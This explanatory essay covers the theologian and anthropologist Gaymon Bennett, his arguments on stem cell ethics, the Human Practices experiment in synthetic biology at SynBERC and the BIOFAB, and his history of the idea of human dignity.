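# Gaymon Bennett: his career and his work on theology, synthetic biology and technology

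## Who was Gaymon Bennett, and how did a theologian come to study biologists?

Gaymon Bennett (1972–2024) was an American theologian and anthropologist who studied how scientists and engineers deal with ethical questions in their work. Between 2006 and 2011 he worked inside two research centres for synthetic biology, the attempt to design and build living systems from standard genetic parts. He taught religion, science and ethics at Arizona State University (ASU) for the last decade of his life. His work is useful to anyone who wants ethicists to work alongside scientists in the laboratory rather than only comment afterwards, because he tried this and wrote at length about where it failed.

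He grew up in Nampa, Idaho, in the Church of the Nazarene, a Protestant denomination. He later served as a minister in the church, according to an author note that The Portobello Bookshop reproduces. His father, Gaymon Bennett Sr., lists his son's degrees in *In Memoriam*: a degree in English from Northwest Nazarene University in 1995, an MA in philosophical theology from the Church Divinity School of the Pacific in 2000, a PhD in the same subject from the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley in 2008, and a second doctorate, in cultural anthropology, from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2011. He moved to the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle in 2011 and to ASU in 2014.

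Bennett earned doctorates from two separate institutions, in anthropology from UC Berkeley and in theology from the Graduate Theological Union, although a 2023 ASU News notice credits both to Berkeley. The title page of Bennett (2011), *Bio-fabrication*, confirms the anthropology degree and lists the anthropologist Paul Rabinow as committee chair. Bennett's old staff page from Seattle, which survives as CultureSmith's *Gaymon Bennett*, places his theology thesis, *On the Care of Human Dignity*, at the Graduate Theological Union. He died on 1 February 2024, as ASU News' *In memoriam* (2024) records, but Worth's *Gaymon Bennett* and Counterbalance's *Gaymon Bennett* still describe him in the present tense.

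### Theology and the natural sciences

While studying for his theology degrees, Bennett worked at the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, a Berkeley organisation that brings theologians and scientists together. A publisher's note on ValoreBooks lists him as communications coordinator for the centre's programme of courses on science and religion. He was later a research fellow there.

Bennett co-edited two volumes in these years with Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian at the Graduate Theological Union. The centre sponsored the first, *Bridging Science and Religion* (Peters and Bennett, 2003), which begins with a method for relating scientific and religious accounts of reality. *The Evolution of Evil* (Bennett, Hewlett and colleagues, 2008) collects essays on how evolutionary biology affects the old Christian problem of why a good God permits suffering. The contents list at Open Library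 includes René Girard on scapegoating, William Dembski on intelligent design, and Bennett on biology, rhetoric and genocide.

His main theological work of the period was a book on stem cells.

### The argument of *Sacred Cells?*

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, so medical researchers hoped to use them to treat heart disease, diabetes, Parkinson's and paralysis. Scientists first derived them from a human embryo in 1998. They let a fertilised egg grow for about five days, until it became a hollow ball of cells called a blastocyst, then broke it open and cultured the cluster of cells inside. The procedure destroys the embryo, and most of the public argument was about that.

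In *Sacred Cells?* (2008), Peters, Lebacqz and Bennett argued that Christians should support the research anyway. Karen Lebacqz was a theological ethicist at the Pacific School of Religion in Berkeley. The three also wrote a short version, *Stem Cell Ethics* (no earlier than 2005), which is easier to follow. They began it by sorting the dispute into three "moral frameworks", each of which leads people to ask some questions and never ask others.

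People in the *embryo protection* framework are mainly concerned with the destruction of the blastocyst. Their principle is to do no harm, and if the embryo has the standing of a person, no benefit can excuse killing it. People in the *nature protection* framework, which the book renames "human protection", fear where biotechnology is heading. Some argue that small steps will lead to a society like Huxley's *Brave New World*. Others, among them Leon Kass, then chair of the US President's Council on Bioethics, hold that techniques such as cloning already violate something essential in human nature, and that our repugnance is evidence of this. People in the *medical benefits* framework, called "future wholeness" in the book, are mainly concerned with the sick, and their principle is to do good. The three theologians illustrated this framework with the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which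 a priest and a Levite do a wounded man no further harm but walk past him. The theologians argued that Christians who block research to avoid doing harm risk doing the same.

A person's framework does not determine whether they support the research. Lebacqz herself had argued that one can treat the embryo as fully human from the start and still support it. Embryo protection is also not the only religious starting point. According to the brief, Jewish and Muslim traditions put personhood well after conception, at forty days or, in some Muslim readings, a hundred and twenty. The brief also says that Muslim couples often give surplus embryos from fertility treatment to laboratories, partly so that no clinic can implant one in a stranger by mistake and create a false claim on the family inheritance.

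The main religious objection came from the Vatican, which made two arguments. The older one is that nobody can detect when God gives an embryo a soul, so to be safe we must protect it from conception. In 1987 the Vatican added that fertilisation produces a new genetic code, that a new code marks a new individual, and that a human individual must be a human person.

Bennett and colleagues answered with both biology and theology. Conception is a process and does not happen at a single moment. For about fourteen days the embryo can still split into twins who share one genome, and two embryos can fuse into one baby who carries two genomes, so a unique genome at fertilisation does not identify a unique person. They also noted that Thomas Aquinas thought the soul arrives weeks after conception, which would leave a five-day blastocyst unprotected. They rejected the view, shared by Aquinas and the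 modern Vatican, that the soul is a thing God places inside a body. In their view, "soul" means a person's relationship with God, who calls people toward him before they are formed.

The biology seriously weakens the 1987 argument. It weakens the older one much less, because someone who will not risk killing a being with a soul can accept everything about twins and still refuse. To persuade that person, the three need their account of the soul as a relationship, but that account can also support the other side. If God calls us before we are formed, a blastocyst may already have been called. They replied in two sentences that God may call in many ways and for many purposes, and that being born need not be the only one. Few Catholics would find that enough. The three in effect conceded this in the brief, where they allowed that Christians of good will may disagree and closed with three rules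 meant for all of them: trust the truth, including scientific truth; use the talents one has been given; and work for human betterment.

They also thought that the quarrel over the embryo had drawn attention away from other questions, such as who would be able to afford the therapies, whether laboratories would pay poor women for eggs, and what the risk to those women's health would be. In the book, they reject the idea that the embryo's moral status is the central question in the ethics of stem cells, and they include chapters on patents and on the conduct of ethicists.

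### Paul Rabinow and the anthropology of the contemporary

By the time *Sacred Cells?* appeared, Bennett was already director of ethics at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), according to the book's author note. The center opened in 2006 with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and Rabinow had brought him in. In an interview with Meyers (2013), *On the Logic of Anthropological Inquiry*, Rabinow remembered Bennett as a theologian who wanted his own discipline to be "more grounded in the workings of the world". This is only one sentence of recollection, but the dates fit it. Bennett was writing with Rabinow by 2007 and finished his theology doctorate in 2008, so he did not leave theology for anthropology.

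Rabinow taught anthropology at Berkeley from 1978 to 2019 and died in April 2021 (Ying, 2021, *UC Berkeley professor emeritus Paul Rabinow dies at age 76*). He had done early fieldwork in Morocco, was a leading interpreter of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, and from the 1980s studied the biotechnology industry around San Francisco. Since the Human Genome Project, the US government had funded research on the "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI) of genetics alongside the science itself. In Rabinow and Keller's *What Kind of Being Is Anthrōpos?* (2016), he complained that this arrangement left ethicists outside the laboratory, studying the consequences of work done there. He also recalled that American ethics reviewers had rejected his proposals to compare genome projects in different countries because, they said, DNA is the same everywhere.

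Rabinow instead wanted what he called the anthropology of the contemporary, the study of practices while they are still taking shape, often with the people who carry them out. A book he wrote with an undergraduate, Talia Dan-Cohen, is an example. The two interviewed scientists, technicians and managers at Celera, a company in Alameda, California, that had the human genome sequence, $300 million and a plan to find the genetic variants behind common diseases. They set out to finish the book before anyone knew whether the plan would work. Rabinow later said it largely did not, and the book records what capable people believed before they knew the outcome. An anthropologist who spends ten or fifteen years on fieldwork, a thesis and a book cannot produce that kind of record in genomics, because the subject will have become history by then.

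In *What is a laboratory in the human sciences?*, Collier, Lakoff and Rabinow (2006) explained the reasoning behind the Anthropology of the Contemporary Research Collaboratory, or ARC, a network of scholars who shared concepts and published working papers. They criticized the "individual project", in which each anthropologist works alone, brands a concept and meets colleagues at conferences where nobody argues about what the field's main problems are. ARC members kept their own fieldwork but developed concepts jointly and compared findings across sites. Seniority mattered in running the network but was not supposed to affect judgments about whether a claim was true. The early topics included vaccination, disease surveillance and synthetic biology. Bennett became one of ARC's principals.

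Stalcup (2011), in *Lab Notes*, described a related classroom experiment, a 2006 Berkeley graduate seminar nicknamed the "labinar", which Rabinow and his students ran like a laboratory. Rabinow moved his chair outside the circle so that students would stop performing for him, but they still turned to see his face. Students raised a finger to ask for clarification and a hand to give an opinion. Small groups worked on one another's field material and reported back, and a note-taker could interrupt anyone to get a point down. The students had wanted to keep good ideas from being lost at the end of term, but the university then retired the software that held their notes and recordings, and only the students' own copies survived.

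Bennett and Rabinow worked together almost every day, for about four hours at a time. Their early ARC paper, *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* (Rabinow and Bennett, 2007), introduced two words that recur in everything they wrote together. "Equipment" is a set of truth claims, feelings and ethical aims made into a working practice. In their example, informed consent, the truth claim was that human beings are autonomous, the feeling was outrage at abuses such as the Tuskegee experiments, and the aim was to protect future research subjects. "Flourishing", their translation of the Greek *eudaemonia*, was the standard by which they proposed to judge whether science contributes to a good life. They insisted that this is different from technical optimisation, because making an organism or a person better at what it already does does not show that doing it is worthwhile.

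The main opponent in the paper is again Leon Kass, who wanted ethicists to work out what is truly valuable in human life before looking at any particular piece of science, and then defend it. Rabinow and Bennett objected that an ethicist who starts there can learn nothing about human beings from biology and can only see it as a threat. They argued that DNA is common to all life and easily altered, so altering it breaks no deep principle in itself, and should be judged by what the altered organism does and whether people live better for it. Bennett evidently brought this way of arguing with him from theology to the laboratory, since the stem cell brief argues similarly. The brief deals with the idea that a soul inside the embryo settles every case in advance, and the paper with the same claim about an essence of human nature. In both, Bennett and his co-authors turned the question toward what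 the research might do for people.

Anthropologists took notice of this programme. *On the anthropology of the contemporary*, the abstract for a 2016 symposium in the journal *HAU*, calls it original and provocative but says colleagues had paid only "spotty attention" to how its parts fit together.

### Seattle and Arizona

Bennett's next post, at the Center for Biological Futures, came through the same circle. Its founder, the molecular biologist Roger Brent, had run the Berkeley institute where ARC was first based. He had also taught a course on genomics and citizenship with Rabinow and pressed him to say what the human sciences could contribute on biological weapons. Brent set up the center after moving to the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center. Fred Hutch's *Center for Biological Futures* (2011) describes the center's purpose as better thinking about how advances in biology affect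 human affairs. It lists the main funder as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies.

Brent's reasons were partly about security. He said in the University of Washington's *Biological futures initiative aims to bring larger ethical issues into non-medical science* (2011) that a talented undergraduate could now recreate the 1918 influenza virus, and he thought safety depended on scientists who saw protection as part of their vocation. Medical researchers had elaborate rules for protecting human subjects, but other scientists mostly learned not to commit fraud, plagiarise or falsify data, and were taught nothing about what they might owe people living in 2050. The centre therefore planned lectures, seminars, research groups and a new kind of ethics training, in partnership with humanities scholars at the university under the philosopher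 Alison Wylie. It had funding for a two-year pilot.

The announcements credit Brent with founding the centre, but according to Bennett's staff page, Bennett helped to found and steer it as a senior research fellow. He was developing three research projects there. One dealt with the ethical language around global biotechnology, another with how American churches had responded to modern biology, and the third with what had been lost when bioethics and biosecurity became separate fields. The third was a natural subject for a centre funded by the intelligence services. He was also helping to prepare teaching modules on the habits and virtues that scientific work requires.

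He began at ASU as an assistant professor of religious studies and rose to associate professor. He supervised work close to his own, including Hammang's *Placeless* (2022), an ethnography of biotechnology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. With Lyle Fearnley and Anthony Stavrianakis, another of Rabinow's students, he edited *Science, Reason, Modernity* (2015), a reader for the anthropology of the contemporary. His own book, *Technicians of Human Dignity*, followed in 2016. From 2020 he was associate director of ASU's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics. The university named him the center's director in 2023, but he died before he could start.

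## What was the Human Practices experiment in synthetic biology, and why did it end?

In 2006 researchers at UC Berkeley, MIT, Harvard, UC San Francisco and Prairie View A&M proposed a five-year project to make synthetic biology a full engineering discipline. The project became SynBERC, directed by the Berkeley chemical engineer Jay Keasling. Its members wanted standard biological components that an engineer could order from a catalogue and expect to work. They divided the research into four "thrusts". Three were technical: parts (stretches of DNA with a known function), devices (parts combined to do a job) and chassis (the host cells that carry them). Rabinow led the fourth, Human Practices, and Bennett ran its ethics module.

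The National Science Foundation (NSF) would not fund the centre without an ethics component, although neither its officials nor the scientists had a clear idea of what that component would do. Synthetic biologists were promising to make living things easy to engineer and to share the know-how widely, which sounded dangerous as well as profitable so soon after the attacks of September 2001. Bennett wrote in his dissertation that funders in America and Europe brought in ethicists and social scientists to deal with ethics, security "and, frankly, public relations".

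### Ethics during the research

Ethicists at the time usually assessed research either before it started or after it was finished. Review boards approved studies in advance, and scholars of the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of science considered how the results might affect society. Government commissions met, published a report and disbanded. Rabinow and Bennett thought much of this was worth keeping, but it suited synthetic biology badly because nobody yet knew what the field's problems would be. They proposed that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists work side by side, so that they could notice difficulties as they arose and respond by changing the research or the arrangements around it.

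They called this collaboration and distinguished it from cooperation. In the glossary of the Rabinow lab's *Fundamental Human Practices*, people who cooperate have the same skills, while people who collaborate have different ones. The 2007 paper also required collaborators to reflect on their basic work habits and adjust them, so a biologist might have to work differently because of something an anthropologist had noticed. Bennett had already seen how bioscientists dealt with ethicists over stem cells, and he did not expect them to take this up readily. The usual division of labour, in which each side does its own job, suited them well enough.

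Keasling's best-known project shows the kind of question Rabinow and Bennett had in mind. His laboratory had altered yeast and *E. coli* to make artemisinin, a malaria drug that otherwise has to come from a Chinese plant. Public health critics worried that a cheap supply would encourage doctors to use the drug alone, which would breed resistance faster. Rabinow and Bennett thought this was a fair point and reported that the synthetic biologists accepted it. The two were more struck by the project's funding, which came from government grants, venture capital, university support and the Gates Foundation. A non-profit company was to take the drug to the countries that needed it. These backers' standards of productivity and accountability differed from the World Health Organization's. Rabinow and Bennett suspected that arguments about whether altering yeast offends against nature had distracted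 people from the consequences of this difference.

The two set themselves three principles for designing the work:

- *Emergence*: ethicists cannot list the problems in advance, so they need ways of learning about them as they appear.
- *Flourishing*: this standard applies to the ethics as well as the science, and it covers courage, friendship and justice as well as health.
- *Remediation*: when people run into a vague difficulty, the ethicist helps them to state it as a definite problem that they can then do something about.

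Flourishing is the hardest of the three to use. The Rabinow lab defined it as a way of thinking about the good that neither assumes moral limits nor relies only on costs and benefits. This definition sets aside the two methods most people would use and gives a biologist very little help in deciding whether to go ahead with a project. The lab had good questions for scientists, such as what it means to work on health or energy at a public university, and whether there is more to it than "careerism and stock options". But in 2007 Rabinow and Bennett said that they did not yet know what flourishing consisted of or whether synthetic biology could add to it.

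### How informed consent works as equipment

Informed consent became equipment in response to a medical scandal. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors did not tell the men what disease they had, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. When the story came out, Congress set up a national commission to protect people who take part in research.

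In Rabinow and Bennett's terms, the belief in autonomy, the outrage and the aim of protecting future subjects became equipment once people built them into a routine. A researcher now writes a protocol, has a review board examine it before the study begins, and explains the study to each volunteer before asking for consent. Doctors have to follow this routine even if they have never heard of Tuskegee.

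People make equipment in response to particular events, so it may not help with later ones. A consent form protects a research subject, but it doesn't address the fear that genetics threatens human nature itself. Bennett gave other examples of ethicists making new equipment when circumstances changed: rules on patients' rights after the AIDS epidemic, and privacy rules once genetic sequences were stored on computers. In each case somebody also had to create a place for the work, such as a review board, a government council or a church commission.

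The word translates the Greek *paraskeuē*, or preparation, which ancient writers used for exercises that ready a person for an uncertain future. The biologists took the word to mean laboratory gear. Bennett thought they were partly right, since he too meant something people design for a purpose and then use.

By this standard, Human Practices fell short of its own example. In 2007 its founders did not know what form their equipment would take. Four years later Bennett wrote that there were still open questions about how to make it and how to tell whether it was appropriate. The group did have maxims for conducting inquiry, which are useful to an anthropologist but far from a routine that a laboratory could adopt.

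### Bennett at the BIOFAB

In November 2009 Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC investigator, announced funding for the BIOFAB, which he would direct with Adam Arkin of Berkeley. Its professional staff would make standard biological parts. Until then the best-known source of parts had been a registry at MIT, which undergraduates filled with their entries to iGEM, an annual competition to build "genetically engineered machines". This arrangement had worked better as education than as engineering. Endy and Bennett agreed that Bennett would join the BIOFAB as director of Human Practices and write his anthropology thesis about it.

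Bennett held the post from January 2010 to March 2011 as a participant observer, studying the biologists while working alongside them. The thesis covers the first six months, when the team was still trying to settle what a standard part was and whether the BIOFAB could make one. Bennett's job was to help the organisation reflect on its own ethics. The directors wanted him to make this reflection routine and give it a "practical" relation to their goals, but they never settled what they meant. Neither described his role in a way that committed the BIOFAB to acting on his findings. One told the public that Bennett was there for "keeping the bioengineers from slipping into nerd rapture", and the other said more privately that he wanted Bennett around because "it was useful".

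The biologists had difficulties too, and Bennett described their position as a double bind. Those best able to standardise parts were the least ready to commit to the idea that living things can be engineered this way. Outsiders often thought the project lacked scientific seriousness, so its staff had to do a technically difficult job while keeping some distance from it. They also had rivals. Some engineers who redesigned chemical pathways in cells thought every pathway was idiosyncratic and had limited use for a catalogue of parts. In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that it had synthesised a bacterium's entire genome and transplanted it into a cell. Some people in the field were already calling standard parts "first-wave" work.

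He thought he was in one too. Funders had invited people like him into the research, but still expected them to endorse the field's promises of technical progress, prosperity, health and security. Technologists tended to think ethics meant reassurance through communication, community building and public education. The biologists kept the authority even though the non-biologists were equals on paper.

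Bennett responded by recording how people behaved, including small acts of care and negligence, loyalty, malice and self-justification. He argued that these show how seriously an institution takes the truth. Both the biologists and his fellow social scientists found this "trivial, irritating, and beside the point". The Human Practices group had expected this reaction. One of its maxims was to be "resolutely second-order", meaning to observe how other people observe and to make their habits visible to them. The group warned that those people would often respond with irritation or indifference, or use their power to silence the observer. The warning proved accurate, but it also makes criticism easier to dismiss. If the anthropologist takes his colleagues' annoyance as evidence that the method is working, he can't also treat it as a sign that he is studying the wrong thing or explaining it badly.

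By the end, Bennett had concluded that the group could work on its own habits but not on the biologists'. At first he asked how the inequality between the two sides arose and how to unsettle it. Later he asked how a person can refuse such an arrangement productively and, if necessary, leave it, which he called an "ethics of exit". He wrote that loyalty to truth and seriousness required him to leave, and he did not regard doing so as simply giving up.

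### The dispute at SynBERC

The wider experiment was failing at the same time. Bennett conceded that its first phase had disappointed him and Rabinow, SynBERC's administrators and biologists, and the NSF. SynBERC removed Rabinow as head of the thrust. *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* (Sharp, 2012), a sympathetic review of the book that followed, called the removal "mysterious and largely unexplained". Rabinow resigned in July 2011, according to a news brief in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Browse By Region*.

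The quarrel became public that October, when Jennifer Gollan reported it in the New York Times. According to Sharp, Rabinow told the paper that SynBERC's scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to the society that funded them, and called them "profoundly irresponsible". The Center for Genetics and Society's *New Buzz around Biological Hazards* complained that the coverage dwelt on gossip about his departure and paid little attention to how SynBERC planned to address the safety problems he had raised.

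SynBERC's managers also had some grounds for complaint. The news brief describes Rabinow's job as making recommendations on protection and readiness. Anyone who thought they were paying for that might reasonably have objected, because Human Practices had deliberately put its main effort elsewhere. Bennett explained why in the dissertation. A risk, in the technical sense, is a danger that can be calculated, and the calculation requires a record of past events. Synthetic biology had seen no conspicuous accidents or attacks, and the events people feared most were likely to be rare and very serious. He therefore doubted that standard risk assessment would do much to prevent them.

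The group did work on security. It responded to a draft report on the governance of synthetic genomics, and *Designing Human Practices* (Rabinow and Bennett, 2012) has a chapter on "dual use", the problem that the same technology can help or harm. Rabinow and Bennett had argued since 2007 that technical safeguards alone could not solve this problem, because the danger also came from people with bad intentions and from a changed political world. In their view, security depends heavily on scientists' character and what they feel responsible for, so Rabinow's accusation of indifference was consistent with his research. But a manager who wanted a list of precautions would probably have thought Rabinow was accusing others of neglecting a job he himself had been hired to do.

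Most of the published detail about daily life at SynBERC comes from Rabinow and Bennett, who were parties to the quarrel. The biologists' side is known mainly from other people's reports of their complaints.

### Was it a successful experiment?

When SynBERC's research director expressed regret that Human Practices had not succeeded, Bennett "vehemently disagreed". He argued in his dissertation that an experiment succeeds if the people running it get through an uncertain situation, work out what went wrong, and learn enough to design the next experiment. A sympathetic critic had told the group that existing power relations doomed the experiment from the start. Bennett thought this was only half right. He accepted that anyone working against those relations would no doubt fail in some way, but he did not consider this a failure of the experiment.

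Reviewers agreed that there was something to learn from *Designing Human Practices*. Sharp found the case against relying on ELSI convincing. Synthetic biology was commercial almost from the beginning, so questions about who chooses the research and who profits arise long before there is a product with "consequences" to study. Sharp blamed the way the field was organised more than any individual scientist.

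The sociologists Andrew Balmer and Kate Bulpin admired the project but were more critical of the book. In their review, they warned that it is short but slow to read, and written for readers who already know the working papers behind it. They also thought it neglected much of the existing research on how scientists work and was uncharitable to the rest. Some synthetic biologists had been blunter, calling the book deliberately obscure or an undignified airing of dirty laundry. Balmer and Bulpin most valued its account of why ELSI habits persist, which it attributed partly to individual stubbornness and partly to how the centre shared out its money and how the NSF managed the grant.

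Bennett's defence is reasonable up to a point. People can learn a lot from a collaboration that breaks down, and few have described one from the inside in such detail. But he had expected the biologists to resist, and when they did, he treated their resistance as a finding about power. A single centre cannot show how much of the trouble came from unequal power and how much from two difficult writers with an unfamiliar vocabulary. Bennett acknowledged that the social scientists' "trained capacities and incapacities" were among the causes. Similar attempts by other people would help separate these explanations.

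### What later researchers made of it

In Britain, Balmer, Bulpin and their colleague Susan Molyneux-Hodgson joined a University of Sheffield project that brought synthetic biology to the water and sewage industry. Liu (2017), in *This is the synthetic biology that is*, reviewed their book about the project and credited Rabinow and Bennett with pioneering the approach. The Sheffield scientists did not treat the sociologists as equals either. The scientists wanted them to represent the public, communicate with it, or mediate between the university and the companies. The sociologists admitted that they never quite became active partners in producing knowledge. This is moderately good evidence for Bennett's view, since different people in a different country ended up in much the same position. *Mapping the Integrative field*, a survey of such collaborations, includes "discordancy", Rabinow's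 term for the trouble, among the difficulties that commonly arise from differences in language, values and power.

The experiment continued in the iGEM competition, though not in a form its founders would have chosen. In 2007 Kristin Fuller, a social science undergraduate, joined Berkeley's team as its anthropologist and kept notes on daily life in the laboratory. She ended up working on the intellectual property issues raised by the team's products. The next year iGEM introduced a prize for the best "human practices advance". In *Left to their own devices*, Balmer and Bulpin (2013) argued that the organisers had kept the name but gone back to ELSI. Most teams added some public engagement or a branding exercise to a project they had already designed. When the Sheffield students interviewed members of other teams, almost all said they had met no ethical problems and did not expect to.

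Balmer and Bulpin tried to restore the original idea with Sheffield's own 2010 team, six students who were engineering *E. coli* to detect cholera in water. Over ten months they developed a piece of equipment called "sociotechnical circuits". The students drew their project as an engineer's circuit diagram that included people and institutions as well as biological parts, and spent several hours a week building and discussing the diagrams. This is closer to a usable tool than anything that came out of SynBERC, because it starts from a kind of drawing engineers already know. But the sociologists later admitted, in a passage Liu quotes, that they had helped make the students more cynical and had encouraged them to think they could change nothing.

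The most direct challenge came from Norway, in Myskja, Nydal and Myhr's *We have never been ELSI researchers* (2014). They write that Rabinow and Bennett were apparently the first to use the term "post-ELSI", and argue that it rests on a caricature. James Watson, who announced the original ELSI programme, said that scientists should think about social outcomes from the start. Some of the scholars the programme supported later attacked the Human Genome Project's basic assumptions. Ethicists had also moved from observing to taking part decades earlier, when doctors began asking for their help with hard cases.

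Rabinow and Bennett had claimed that the genome project's funders agreed to support ELSI only if it stayed downstream of the science. Myskja and colleagues found some support for this in histories of the programme, including a complaint that the way it was organised tended to suppress topics such as biological warfare. But they did not think that its leaders' public statements fitted a deliberate plan to keep ethicists outside. Their history is persuasive, and it suggests that Human Practices was less of a break with the past than its founders supposed.

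Myskja and colleagues were also worried about funding, because the Research Council of Norway had begun to issue calls limited to "experiments of collaboration", which shut out scholars who wanted to study science in other ways. They wanted independent outside scrutiny to continue alongside the embedded kind. Events at SynBERC are a good argument for their position, because the centre that had brought Rabinow in to lead its ethics work could also remove him.

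## What did Bennett argue about human dignity?

People appeal to human dignity, the idea that every person has a worth that is intrinsic and cannot be traded away, in arguments about asylum, genetics, human rights and assisted dying. Bennett (2016), in *Technicians of Human Dignity*, asked how dignity became something that institutions claim to protect. He did not try to settle whether the concept is valid. (Bennett's book came out in November 2015 with 2016 on its title page, so listings disagree about the date.)

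Bennett came to the question of human dignity through a dispute over embryonic stem cell research that he had failed to settle. In the early 2000s he was research assistant to the ethics board of Geron, a Californian company that controlled the intellectual property needed to sell products made from human embryonic stem cells. Richard Doerflinger, who spoke for the US Catholic bishops, told the Senate that defending human life and promoting human dignity are the same thing, so research that destroys embryos violates dignity. Geron's board answered with a paper supporting the research, but its reasoning satisfied almost nobody. That reasoning was close to that of Britain's Warnock Report of 1984, which held that nothing can be a person until it is at least a distinct individual.

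Bennett and his theological colleagues then tried to redefine dignity as something people bring about in making a just future, rather than something they have by nature. He later admitted that he had enjoyed the fight and had helped prolong the deadlock by offering a rival definition. He decided it would be more useful to find out where the bishops' idea of dignity had come from.

### What changed after 1945

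Bennett argued that the meaning of "dignity" changed after the Second World War. Earlier thinkers had derived dignity from something else about human beings, such as their reason or their creation in God's image. Many also thought people had to work for it. The Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, for example, pictured a human being climbing from beast to angel. After the war, diplomats and churchmen began to treat dignity as something that everyone already has and that modern governments, markets and sciences threaten.

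Bennett called this newer idea "archonic", a term his former co-editor Ted Peters had coined from the Greek words for "beginning" and "ruler". An archonic norm is present from the start and is the standard for judging whatever happens afterwards. It also needs no outside support, so people who think this way in effect base human dignity on human dignity itself.

Schools and monasteries can help people cultivate a quality they don't yet have, but if everyone already has dignity in full, an institution can only protect it. Dignity also fits badly with what Foucault called biopolitics, the management of a population's health through statistics. A health ministry succeeds when the death rate falls, even if some people do worse, but someone defending dignity cannot accept harm to some people in exchange for a lower death rate.

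Protecting everyone's dignity is also an enormous job. Foucault used the term "pastoral power" for a shepherd's duty to care for the whole flock and for each sheep in it. An abbot can attempt this in a monastery, but no institution can do it for all of humanity. Bennett speculated that this is why people so often act on dignity through emergency interventions, which reduce the duty to a list of crises. He may be right, although a shortage of money and reluctant governments would produce the same pattern.

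The "technicians" of the title are the bishops, diplomats and bioethicists who set the terms on which others could later put dignity into practice.

### The Vatican

Pope John XXIII opened the Second Vatican Council in October 1962 before nearly 2,500 bishops. For much of the previous century, the Vatican had repudiated the modern world. John wanted the bishops to care for people outside the church without first demanding that they convert, so he appealed to dignity, which both sides already valued. He told the bishops that people were increasingly convinced of the dignity of the human person and were already inclined, of their own accord, to condemn the errors of the age.

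The bishops worked this out in *Gaudium et spes*, a document they approved in late 1965 after dozens of revisions. They taught that God calls human beings into existence for communion with him and unity with one another, and that human dignity lies in this call. Because the call is part of human nature, unbelievers have dignity too. The church's job is to explain what dignity requires under modern conditions. Pope Paul VI had already presented the idea to the UN General Assembly that October, when he described the UN and the church as sharing a mission to unite humanity.

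This case fits Bennett's scheme less well than the others, because a dignity that comes from God's call has a source outside itself. He answers that the bishops placed the call inside human nature, so that dignity belongs fully to the human being. That is a fair reading of *Gaudium et spes*, but it depends on a theology of nature and grace that the bishops disputed throughout the council.

They also disagreed about John's optimism. Bishops from South America, Africa, Asia and the communist countries saw a world of exploitation and wanted the document to put that first. The drafters compromised by describing the modern world as both powerful and weak, because its technology had advanced faster than its understanding of what people need.

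The council left another problem unresolved. The bishops wanted to say that anyone can recognise dignity, which makes it unclear why the world needs the church to explain it. They also wanted to say that people can understand dignity only through Christ, as one passage of *Gaudium et spes* suggests, which gives unbelievers little reason to listen. Bennett thought their new position put the church's own role in question, since Catholics could now work with anyone who defended dignity. In Latin America the council's teaching helped to justify the political work of liberation theologians, and also inspired the Vatican's legal response to them. In richer countries the Vatican used dignity mainly to judge the life sciences, from *in vitro* fertilisation to stem cells.

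### The United Nations

The UN Commission on Human Rights, which drafted the Universal Declaration of 1948, wanted dignity to restrain national governments. Its members had just seen what a state could do to people under its own authority, but they were writing for an organisation made up of states. They debated whether to set up international courts in every member country that would be outside that country's jurisdiction, but left national sovereignty intact. They declared that human beings have dignity and called for its recognition, without defining the word or arguing for it.

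In his *Review of Technicians of Human Dignity* (2017), Nathan Emmerich of Queen's University Belfast explains that dignity, though undefined, gives a moral mandate to the specific rights listed alongside it. It takes its practical meaning from those rights and does not by itself determine what states must do.

The UN's approach broke down over enforcement, because the commission had asked for recognition and created no binding obligation. Bennett titled his first chapter on the UN "Incapacity by Design". Dignity and human rights took almost another quarter of a century to become workable, mostly through the efforts of charities and campaigners. Organisations such as Oxfam and Lutheran World Relief took up the UN's idea of intrinsic worth, and human rights observers used it to deny that sovereignty always comes first. The vagueness probably helped, because governments could vote for a declaration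 that did not bind them, and campaigners later held them to it.

### Leon Kass and the President's Council

Leon Kass was the first chair of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government in the 2000s. Rabinow and Bennett analysed his position as equipment, as they had done with informed consent. Its truth claim was that biotechnology can make us more or less human, its feeling was a measure of fear, and its aim was to protect what is truly valuable in human life from scientific excess. Kass thought what is valuable is the same in every time and place.

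Kass had a good reason to want a fixed standard, because medicine's idea of "normal" changes. If enough healthy people take a drug to concentrate, employers may start to treat everyone else as deficient, and an ethicist who takes his standard from current practice will have trouble objecting. The Council took up such cases in *Beyond Therapy*, its 2003 report on using medicine for purposes other than treating disease. According to Bennett, the Council connected dignity with how people strive to overcome their limitations. Someone who believes that will worry about a drug that produces the same result without the effort.

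Rabinow and Bennett object that an ethicist who fixes human nature in advance can see science only as a threat. This is too strong as a general claim, because a fixed standard can also be a reason to welcome a discovery. Someone who has always thought health is part of a good life, for example, will welcome a new malaria drug. The objection works better against dignity in particular. If everyone has full dignity from the start, biology cannot add to it, and a scientist can at most avoid damaging it.

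Rabinow and Bennett objected to using dignity to draw "moral bright lines" around forbidden research. Even in 2007, they were not trying to get rid of the concept, since they listed it as a component of their own standard, flourishing. They had not yet defined flourishing, so their alternative was unfinished.

Bennett contributed to a related debate at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. His "Nature Natured and Nature Denatured" is one of nine commentaries in *Synthetic Future* on the lead article by Kaebnick, Gusmano and Murray. The three wanted society to consider whether to go ahead with synthetic biology while it could still stop or change direction, before the applications were well established. Human Practices had started from the opposite expectation, that ethicists cannot identify the main problems until the research is under way. "Nature natured" translates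 *natura naturata*, a medieval term for nature as a finished product, which is close to the view of human nature that Rabinow and Bennett attributed to Kass.

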